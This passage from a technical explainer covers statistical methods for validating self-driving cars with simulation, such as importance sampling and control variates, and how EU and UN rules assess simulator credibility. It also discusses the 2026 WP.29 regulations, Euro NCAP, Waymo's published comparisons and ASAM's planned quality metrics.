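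In the basic experiment, a simulated automated car drove 400 metres at a time on a two-lane motorway. It crashed in about one in 310 runs among the trained background cars and one in 6.3 million in ordinary simulated traffic. After weighting, the two rates agreed. To estimate the crash rate to within 30%, Feng and colleagues needed about 91,000 runs on average instead of 190 million, or 2,100 times fewer. For 25-kilometre drives on a three-lane motorway, they still needed about 940 times fewer runs.

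The comparison with ordinary traffic used 234 million runs, which works out to only about 37 crashes. An estimate from so few crashes is uncertain by about a third in either direction, so the comparison could not have revealed an error in the weighting smaller than that.

Feng and colleagues then tested a real Lincoln MKZ, running the open-source driving system Autoware, among virtual cars on two test tracks in Michigan. The estimate took 156 tests on a motorway track and 117 on an urban one. Reaching the same precision with ordinary virtual traffic would have taken more than 20 million tests on each track, which is not feasible with a real car.

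Feng and colleagues call all these results unbiased, meaning that the estimates have the same expected value as those from ordinary simulated traffic. They treat that traffic as representative of real roads because they built it from recorded driving. Importance sampling removes most of the sampling error but does not change the bias $b$. If simulated drivers brake more reliably than real ones, 91,000 weighted runs and 190 million ordinary runs will both underestimate the crash rate. The experiments varied only the road layout and the other vehicles, so they did not cover other conditions such as weather.

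Later work has addressed some of the weak points. The network has to learn which manoeuvres are dangerous from stand-in driving models, whose weaknesses may differ from those of the car under test. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) combines several stand-ins and adjusts the mix to the tested car as results come in. This should help with failures like the misread road sign if at least one stand-in has a similar weakness or the car fails early in testing.

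*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test programme for independent assessors that includes importance sampling. The simulated drivers make mistakes, such as overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. Liu and colleagues adjust the probability of each kind of mistake, by a factor of between 0.5 and 2 in each round, until the mix of simulated crash types resembles the real one. They assume that the number of crashes is proportional to the number of mistakes, and they adjust in rounds because they say this holds only for small changes.

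Adjusting a traffic model to match crash statistics is a sensible correction when the model produces too few crashes. But the model's agreement with those statistics is then no longer independent evidence that it is accurate, because it was fitted to them. An independent test would need crash data from another place or period.

### Correcting a simulated average with paired tests

Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated runs a developer needs. To get by with fewer real tests, the developer can use control variates, a method that uses simulation to correct for which situations the real car happened to encounter.

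For example, a car might keep an average of 10 metres from the nearest vehicle in 100 real drives. The average is 10.5 metres in simulated copies of those drives and 11 metres in 10,000 simulated drives. The 100 drives were apparently harder than usual, which lowered their average by half a metre. Adding that half metre to the real average gives a better estimate of 10.5 metres. If the simulator makes every distance half a metre too long, the error cancels out because it raises both simulated averages equally.

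In general, with $n$ paired tests and $k$ further simulated ones, the estimate is

$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i - \beta G_i) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j$

Here $F_i$ is the real result of a paired test, $G_i$ its simulated result and $G'_j$ the result of an additional simulated test. The factor $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction, and in the example it was 1. With the best choice of $\beta$, the variance is

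$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\text{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,r^2\right)$

where $r$ is the correlation between real and simulated results. With plentiful simulation, $k/(k+n)$ approaches 1 and the variance falls by the factor $1-r^2$. At $r = 0.8$ this is 0.36, so 100 paired tests are worth 100/0.36, or about 278 real tests alone. With only 300 additional simulated tests, they are worth about 192. Even with unlimited simulation, the remaining uncertainty depends on the number of real tests.

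*Sim2Val*, which replayed road events in NVIDIA's simulator, applies this method to the results. For junctions, the researchers had 138 paired events and 781 simulated ones. The real and simulated distances to the nearest vehicle had a correlation of 0.995, partly because differences between the junctions affect both results alike. The method made the estimate of the average distance as precise as one from 807 real events. The estimate moved from 10.6 to 9.6 metres, and its standard error fell from about 1.0 to 0.4 metres.

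A second experiment used open-loop tests, which take little compute, to help estimate the results of closed-loop tests. For driving near long vehicles, the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.79, and adding the open-loop results made an estimate from 350 closed-loop tests as precise as one from 715 closed-loop tests alone. Both kinds of test were simulated, so the experiment shows that the statistical method works but doesn't show that a simulator predicts real driving.

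In the third experiment, with a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulated and real errors in following a commanded speed was only 0.07, and the simulator reduced the variance by just 0.3%. The researchers then trained a small network to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62 but used up 50 of the 200 paired tests. *Sim2Val* reports that matching the result without simulation would take 38% more real tests. That calculation seems to leave out the pairs used for training, because the variance fell by only 6%, about as much as it would have with 13 more real tests.

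Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, criticise the confidence intervals in *Sim2Val* because the method estimates its variance from the paired tests, and that estimate can be too low when there are few pairs. In their simulated trials, Sim2Val's intervals missed the true average more often as simulated tests were added. Their own method gives intervals that are valid for any number of tests, but the gain from simulation is smaller. For a robot arm with a correlation of 0.72, 60 paired tests were as informative as roughly 80 real ones, compared with about 115 under the variance formula. At a correlation of about zero, simulation brought no benefit. When they used up to 50,000 simulated tests, the intervals stopped shrinking after the first few thousand, because the paired tests limit how narrow the intervals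 can get.

*Sim2Val* needs a simulated copy of each real test, run with the same policy, and developers often lack these copies. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on tests of older policies or tests from other countries to predict a policy's result from the camera image and the car's motion. It then uses tests of the current policy to correct the network's errors. When a policy trained on US recordings was due to move to Germany, US results reduced the variance of its estimated path error by 15 to 20%. Another experiment used closed-loop results from AlpaSim in place of real driving. Results from five earlier versions of a policy reduced the variance of the estimate for the sixth by 38.4%, so 200 tests gave about the same precision as 325 would have without the earlier results.

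None of these driving experiments estimates a crash rate. If 100 paired drives all end without a crash, both in simulation and in reality, the correlation can't be calculated because the results don't vary. Even if the developer knew that $r$ was 0.8, the 100 pairs would be equivalent to 278 crash-free drives, which would bound the crash probability only at about 1% per drive. Control variates are therefore best suited to quantities that vary from drive to drive, such as clearance or lateral error. The developer needs another model to get from an average clearance to a crash rate, and *Sim2Val* warns that an average may miss the rare cases that matter for safety.

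### Conditions outside the sample

All these calculations assume that the tests are a fair sample of future driving. A fleet that has driven 300 million miles in dry cities has a bound for dry cities. If 2% of its future miles are in snow, the overall crash rate will be

$0.98\,p_{\text{dry}} + 0.02\,p_{\text{snow}}$

and the tests say nothing about $p_{\text{snow}}$. With one crash per million miles in the dry and 100 per million in snow, the overall rate is about three per million, and two thirds of the crashes happen in conditions that nobody tested. A new version of the policy causes the same problem even on familiar roads, since the old miles describe a different driver.

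A bound on simulator bias also applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. Fifty dry-road tests in which the simulator and the real car agree don't limit how often the simulator will wrongly predict safe driving on wet roads, where the tyre model and the camera images may both be wrong. Errors in exposure weights are harder to notice, because a scenario missing from the list gets a weight of zero. Similarly, in importance sampling, an event that the traffic model can't produce has $p(x) = 0$, so it contributes nothing to the estimate, whatever the choice of $q$.

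A control-variate correction learned in one driving condition can leave errors in another. If the simulator overstates clearance by half a metre on dry roads and by three metres in rain, a correction learned from dry pairs leaves the estimate for rain 2.5 metres too high. The interval around that estimate may still be narrow, because thousands of simulated rainy drives give similar results. Luo and colleagues therefore allow training data from anywhere but require the tests in the final estimate to come from the conditions in which the car will drive.

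Some extrapolation is unavoidable, because nobody can test every speed and distance. Liu and colleagues make theirs explicit in a separate test of basic driving skills. If a car passes a cut-in at one distance and relative speed, they count cut-ins within a range of similar distances and speeds as passed too. The range is smaller for harder tests. In their example, they set the probability that this range contains no failures to 1. That is reasonable for a policy whose behaviour changes gradually, but a neural network may brake for a car 20 metres ahead and fail to detect it at 21. A developer can check the assumption by running extra cases between those already passed, which is easy in simulation. This doesn't work for snow or a new city, where the developer has no passed cases and has to collect real tests before any of these formulas applies.

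## What regulators and test bodies accept as simulation evidence

In the EU, an approval authority must approve an automated driving system before the manufacturer can sell it. When a developer relies on simulated results, the authority can't repeat every simulated drive, so it assesses the toolchain, meaning all the programs, models and data that produced the results. Regulators call this a credibility assessment.

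The method comes from UNECE, the UN commission whose vehicle forum, WP.29, writes rules for most large car markets. According to Siemens, UNECE presented it in February 2021 as the New Assessment/Test Method, or NATM. It combines simulation with track tests, road tests and audits. WP.29 received the guidelines in June 2022, according to *New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving (NATM) Guidelines* (2022), an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Two months later, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) made a very similar assessment binding in the EU. The EU version is the better guide to what a manufacturer has to do.

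### From intended use to a simulation handbook

The manufacturer first sets out the intended use by describing the toolchain, the objective of the tests and how the results will support the safety argument. It also justifies its modelling assumptions and explains how much fidelity the tests need. At this stage, it must also justify the tolerance it will allow between simulated and real results, for which the regulation gives no figure.

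How closely a model is assessed depends on how badly people could be hurt if the model is wrong and how much the simulated results influence the driving system. Some models need the full assessment, some need none, and the assessor decides for those in between.

For model management, the manufacturer must store every version of the toolchain that produced data for certification and be able to trace each result to its version. If an update turns out to have changed the tyre forces, an auditor can find the results that came from the old model. The manufacturer must also show that the people who validate and use the toolchain have the right training.

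The regulation is unclear about who judges the team's expertise. It bases the judgement on how the manufacturer applies ISO 9001, a quality-management standard, or something similar. It then adds that the authority "may not substitute its judgment" on the team's expertise "with that of the manufacturer". Read literally, this forbids the authority from deferring to the manufacturer. The drafters may have meant that the authority can't overrule the manufacturer, which would fit better with the ISO 9001 provision.

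The manufacturer records which data it used to validate the models, how good those data were and how it fitted the models' parameters. These provisions don't explicitly require separate data for fitting and validating. A manufacturer could therefore keep complete records and still repeat the weakness of the Monza study, which tested its base model on the same lap used to fit it.

The next step is verification, in which engineers check that the programs solve their own equations correctly. They look for errors in the code, estimate numerical errors and vary the inputs to see which affect the results most. For a lane-keeping test, they might halve the time step and see whether the car's path changes, then reduce the tyre grip by 10% and check the path again. If a model has random elements, the manufacturer must report how much its results vary and be able to reproduce any run exactly. These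 requirements would expose much of the flakiness that researchers found in CARLA and BeamNG.

The manufacturer then compares the simulation with physical measurements, a step the regulation calls validation. The comparison may use single values such as a detection rate, signals over time such as speed and position, or events such as the moment the vehicle brakes. The manufacturer can check separate models, the vehicle with its surroundings, the sensors with their surroundings, or the integrated system. The regulation requires "one or more" of these, depending on the toolchain's purpose. Validating models separately could therefore satisfy the wording, although errors that are harmless in each model may add up to a wrong verdict in a closed loop.

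The manufacturer must also estimate the uncertainty in the inputs, the parameters and the structure of the models, and work out how much uncertainty this causes in the results. If necessary, it adds a safety margin. Suppose a car passes if it stays within 0.5 metres of the lane centre, and the standard uncertainties in its lateral error are 0.10 metres from the position of the lane edges, 0.08 from the camera images and 0.05 from the vehicle model. If the three are independent, the total is

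$\sqrt{0.10^2 + 0.08^2 + 0.05^2} \approx 0.14 \text{ metres}$

With a margin of twice this uncertainty, the car would have to stay within about 0.23 metres of the centre in simulation. But if all three errors tend to push the car the same way in the same sharp bends, they add up to a combined uncertainty of 0.23 metres. The margin then grows to 0.46 metres, and the car would have to stay within 0.04 metres of the centre, which hardly any policy could do. The regulation requires a suitable margin but gives no formula, so the assessor has to check whether the errors are independent.

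The assessment ends with an "envelope", the range of conditions in which the authority will accept the toolchain's results. The manufacturer lists the scenarios used for validation and the limits of their parameters. Under the regulation, these scenarios should also be enough to show that the toolchain performs the same way outside them, but comparisons on dry roads can't show this for snow.

All of this goes into a document that the regulation calls a simulation handbook. The authority must assess the documentation and may run its own physical tests.

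### A CarMaker result on a map-derived road

Suppose a developer wants approval for a camera-based policy and submits lane-keeping results from CarMaker. The developer built a simulated 40 km country road from OpenStreetMap coordinates and ran the policy on it at 70 km/h, using tyres from CarMaker's library that were modelled on a similar car's. The simulated car stayed within 0.3 metres of the lane centre, and the developer claims that the real car will stay within half a metre of it on the real road.

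The result is a useful start, but most of the handbook would be empty:

| Part of the assessment | What the developer has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | A claim about one road | The speeds, weather and light that the claim covers, and a justified tolerance |
| Model management | The current project files | Stored versions of the simulator, road, vehicle data and policy behind each result |
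| Data | Map coordinates and a library tyre | Surveyed lane edges and banking, and measurements of this car's tyres and steering |
| Verification | A road that loads and runs | A check for phantom bends, estimates of numerical error, and tests of sensitivity to grip and delay |
| Physical comparison | Nothing | Measured manoeuvres, matched camera images, and lane-keeping runs with the real car |
| Uncertainty | One figure for lateral error | A range for each source of error, and a safety margin |
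| Limits | Nothing | The conditions in which the authority may rely on the results |

The 0.3 metres would already exceed the 0.23-metre limit in the favourable version of the earlier example, which assumed lane edges known to within about 10 centimetres. The lane edges of a road drawn from map coordinates are less certain than that. The developer should therefore survey a few kilometres of the road and drive the real car there before working on finer details such as numerical error.

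Even a complete handbook would not cover all the driving that the regulation requires. The regulation's lane-keeping tests last at least five minutes each, or nearly 6 km at 70 km/h. They include a lead vehicle that swerves within its lane and another vehicle driving close beside the car, neither of which appears on an empty virtual road. The other vehicle has to be a car in some tests and a motorcycle or similar in others.

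The regulation covers only fully automated vehicles. If a human driver supervises the lane keeping, UN Regulation 171 on driver control assistance systems applies instead. The version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, has a separate annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains, so developers can't avoid the assessment just by having a driver supervise.

### The rules in December 2026

In June 2026, WP.29 adopted two sets of rules for automated driving that share much of their content but differ in legal effect. One is a UN regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) gives its number as 185 and lists cars, buses, trucks and some light vehicles among those covered. The other is a global technical regulation, which countries such as the United States and China can build into their own vehicle rules.

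Neither gives a manufacturer a finished route to approval yet. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported that the rules would take effect in January 2027. The UN regulation is not yet in force in December 2026, and the legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives countries six months to object to it. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force at the end of that period, in late January 2027.

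Both sets of rules make simulation part of a larger safety case. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes the global regulation as requiring virtual, track and real-world testing, along with monitoring after the vehicles are on the road. The best public account of the simulation requirements is *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* by London, who works for the simulator company rFpro. It describes the draft adopted by a WP.29 working party in January. The draft required manufacturers to document their toolchains' purpose, limits, assumptions, sources of uncertainty and numerical errors, and to explain any discrepancies between simulated and real results. It set no minimum fidelity, but the quality of the simulation had to be proportionate to the risk.

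The details of how authorities will check all this were still under debate in spring 2026. A European Commission proposal from April, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let authorities confirm the manufacturer's evidence with virtual tests, within the limits of the toolchain. This would save track time, but if the authority uses the manufacturer's own toolchain, its confirmation will contain the same errors as the original result. A proposal from the engineering society SAE, also in GlobalAutoRegs, would let the assessor identify missing scenarios and request more evidence, which would help more, particularly if that evidence came from a real car. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) describes a draft guide to both sets of rules, with a refined version due at a meeting in September.

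The EU's 2022 regulation has limited sales of driverless vehicles to small series of up to 1,500 registrations a year for each type. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) begins to lift that limit for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. The amendment adds parking tests and leaves the credibility assessment unchanged. It lets the approval authority set the pass and fail criteria for the parking tests, while the manufacturer still proposes the accuracy criteria for its own simulator.

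The United States does not approve vehicles before sale, and manufacturers certify their own. In *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, asked for comments on the draft, including its technical merit and possible conflicts with US standards. It explained that each country has to put the global regulation through its own process and may decide not to incorporate it. The June vote therefore didn't by itself oblige US manufacturers to write a simulation handbook.

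China is preparing stricter rules. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that mandatory national standards will build on the global regulation, with more detailed requirements for vehicles that drive themselves in some or most conditions. According to 王 (2026), in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*, the standard had been drafted by June and was awaiting approval. It includes standardised test scenarios, which would make results from different manufacturers easier to compare. However, these scenarios don't make a simulator more accurate, and manufacturers will know in advance which ones to prepare for.

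In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the goal that automated vehicles be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act has no accuracy requirements for simulators and leaves the detailed safety principles and authorisation rules to the government.

### Ratings and published safety cases

Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars safety ratings, can't approve or ban cars, but manufacturers care a great deal about its ratings. Its virtual-testing protocol goes further than the EU's credibility assessment in one important respect. Euro NCAP itself sets the number of physical checks and how far simulated results may differ from physical ones, so a manufacturer can't choose a looser tolerance to suit its simulation model.

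The protocol also permits idealised perception, in which the simulated car is given the exact positions of other road users. A good result is therefore no evidence that the real car would detect them. The physical checks can reveal a missed detection only if they include the conditions that cause it. Even if ten randomly chosen checks all matched the simulation, up to about a quarter of the remaining results could still be wrong, by the calculation used for crash-free miles.

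Developers also publish simulation evidence that no regulator has asked for. In its collision-avoidance testing, Waymo puts its driving software into simulated conflicts, such as another car pulling out in front of it. It compares the results with those of a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and always watching the conflict. This is a demanding benchmark because many real crashes involve drivers who are drunk, tired or looking elsewhere.

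When a simulator compares driving software with a model of a human driver, an error such as too much tyre grip helps both and may not change which does better, as in a comparison of two policy versions. Errors in the simulated sensor data affect only the software, because the human model doesn't use a camera or lidar. If unusually clean images let the software detect a car 0.2 seconds too early, it gains 3 metres over the human model at 15 metres per second. To judge a published comparison, a reader therefore needs to know how Waymo checked the simulated sensor inputs, as well as how many conflicts the software avoided.

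Like other tests on selected scenarios, this one doesn't give a crash rate by itself. But few companies have as many real driving records as Waymo to check their simulated results against. A new company with an equally detailed simulation report but very few road miles would have much weaker evidence.

### The case for assessing the toolchain

Supporters of credibility assessment argue that a toolchain can be dependable for a limited claim once its users know the conditions in which it works. If a manufacturer has measured a car's tyres and compared simulated and real stops on dry asphalt at 30, 50 and 70 km/h, a simulated stop at 60 km/h on the same surface is probably reliable. Physically testing every speed would take a lot of track time, and the authority would learn very little from it.

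London argues that an authority could also use the documents after an incident to go back through the whole development chain and see where an error occurred. Without stored versions and traceable data, it would have to rely on the manufacturer's account of what was simulated. The EU regulation also requires manufacturers to report each year how their vehicles perform in service and demonstrate that this is consistent with the safety assessed before sale. If a toolchain overestimated safety, the discrepancy should eventually appear in these reports, although for rare crashes it could take years.

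MITRE's *Advancing the Use of Simulation in ADS Safety Assurance* (2024) found that many people in the field wanted simulation to play a larger part in safety cases but hesitated to rely on it because they doubted the quality of the inputs and because companies keep their driving systems secret. A credibility assessment directly addresses the doubts about inputs. It helps with secrecy only within the approval process, because the regulation requires manufacturers to give the handbook to the authority but not to publish it.

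### Who decides what is close enough

The main objection is that an authority can enforce every step and still accept a poor simulator, because manufacturers set their own tolerances. Two manufacturers might compare the same simulated and real bend and both find a difference of 0.3 metres. If the more cautious one has set its tolerance at 0.2 metres and the other at 0.4 metres, only the less cautious manufacturer's toolchain passes. Both have followed the EU regulation, provided that they can justify their choice.

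One good reason not to put a single number into law is that a difference of 0.3 metres may not matter in a wide motorway lane but could decide the verdict in a narrow street. London thinks the UN draft avoids a threshold because accuracy depends so much on how the user configures the simulator. Regulators could still set different thresholds for different uses, since this is only an argument against a universal one. ISO test methods for vehicle handling have long included tolerances, though the parties may sometimes agree on others.

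Without fixed thresholds, the outcome depends heavily on the assessor. In the CarMaker example, an experienced assessor would ask where the lane edges came from and whether anyone had measured the steering delay. A less experienced one might see convincing images, a detailed vehicle model and a long document, and not notice that no real car had driven the road. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has published technical guidance on assessing virtual toolchains, which should help but can't replace the experience of having seen simulators fail.

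If one authority approves a system by mistake, other countries can also end up accepting it, because countries that apply UN regulations recognise each other's approvals. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Switzerland's representative asked during drafting whether a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities also covered those that receive an approval from abroad, and the UK's representative replied that it covered only the authority granting the approval. A manufacturer with weak simulation evidence would therefore have a reason to look for a lenient or inexperienced authority.

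Physical tests are also incomplete evidence if they don't match the claim. Lambertenghi and colleagues don't assume that a comparison is stronger because more of it is physical. For the lane-keeping claim, the most informative test is a set of lane-keeping runs with the real policy in the real car, scored by the same half-metre criterion. The EU assessment allows such a comparison but doesn't specifically require one, or require the number of false passes to be reported.

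Some groups outside the regulators welcome the new rules but are cautious about them. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the FIA, the world motoring federation, calls them the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

The standards body ASAM is trying to supply some of the missing measurements. In December 2025 it started a project called Quantifying Simulation Quality to develop a common data format for quality metrics, with weights that depend on the use. Participants include BMW, Mercedes-Benz, IPG Automotive and several other simulator companies. ASAM says no standardised metrics exist for simulation frameworks and models, particularly for sensors, though vehicle dynamics is a rare exception. It plans a public review in May 2027 and a release in July 2027, so authorities had no ASAM standard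 to apply in 2026. *Measuring the unmeasurable* (Khan, 2026), a talk scheduled for November by the head of a participating company, describes the gap in the same terms.

ASAM expects that authorities could use the metrics to set minimum requirements, though it does not intend to rank simulators. Authorities would need to choose the weights carefully, because high scores on some parts can offset a low score on another. Suppose a lane-keeping toolchain scores 0.95 for its images, 0.95 for its vehicle model and 0.30 for its road, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%. The weighted average is 0.82, so the toolchain would meet a minimum of 0.8 even though its road is useless for the test. A separate minimum for each part would prevent this. The authority would also need to state how far the lane edges of a map-derived road may be from their surveyed positions.
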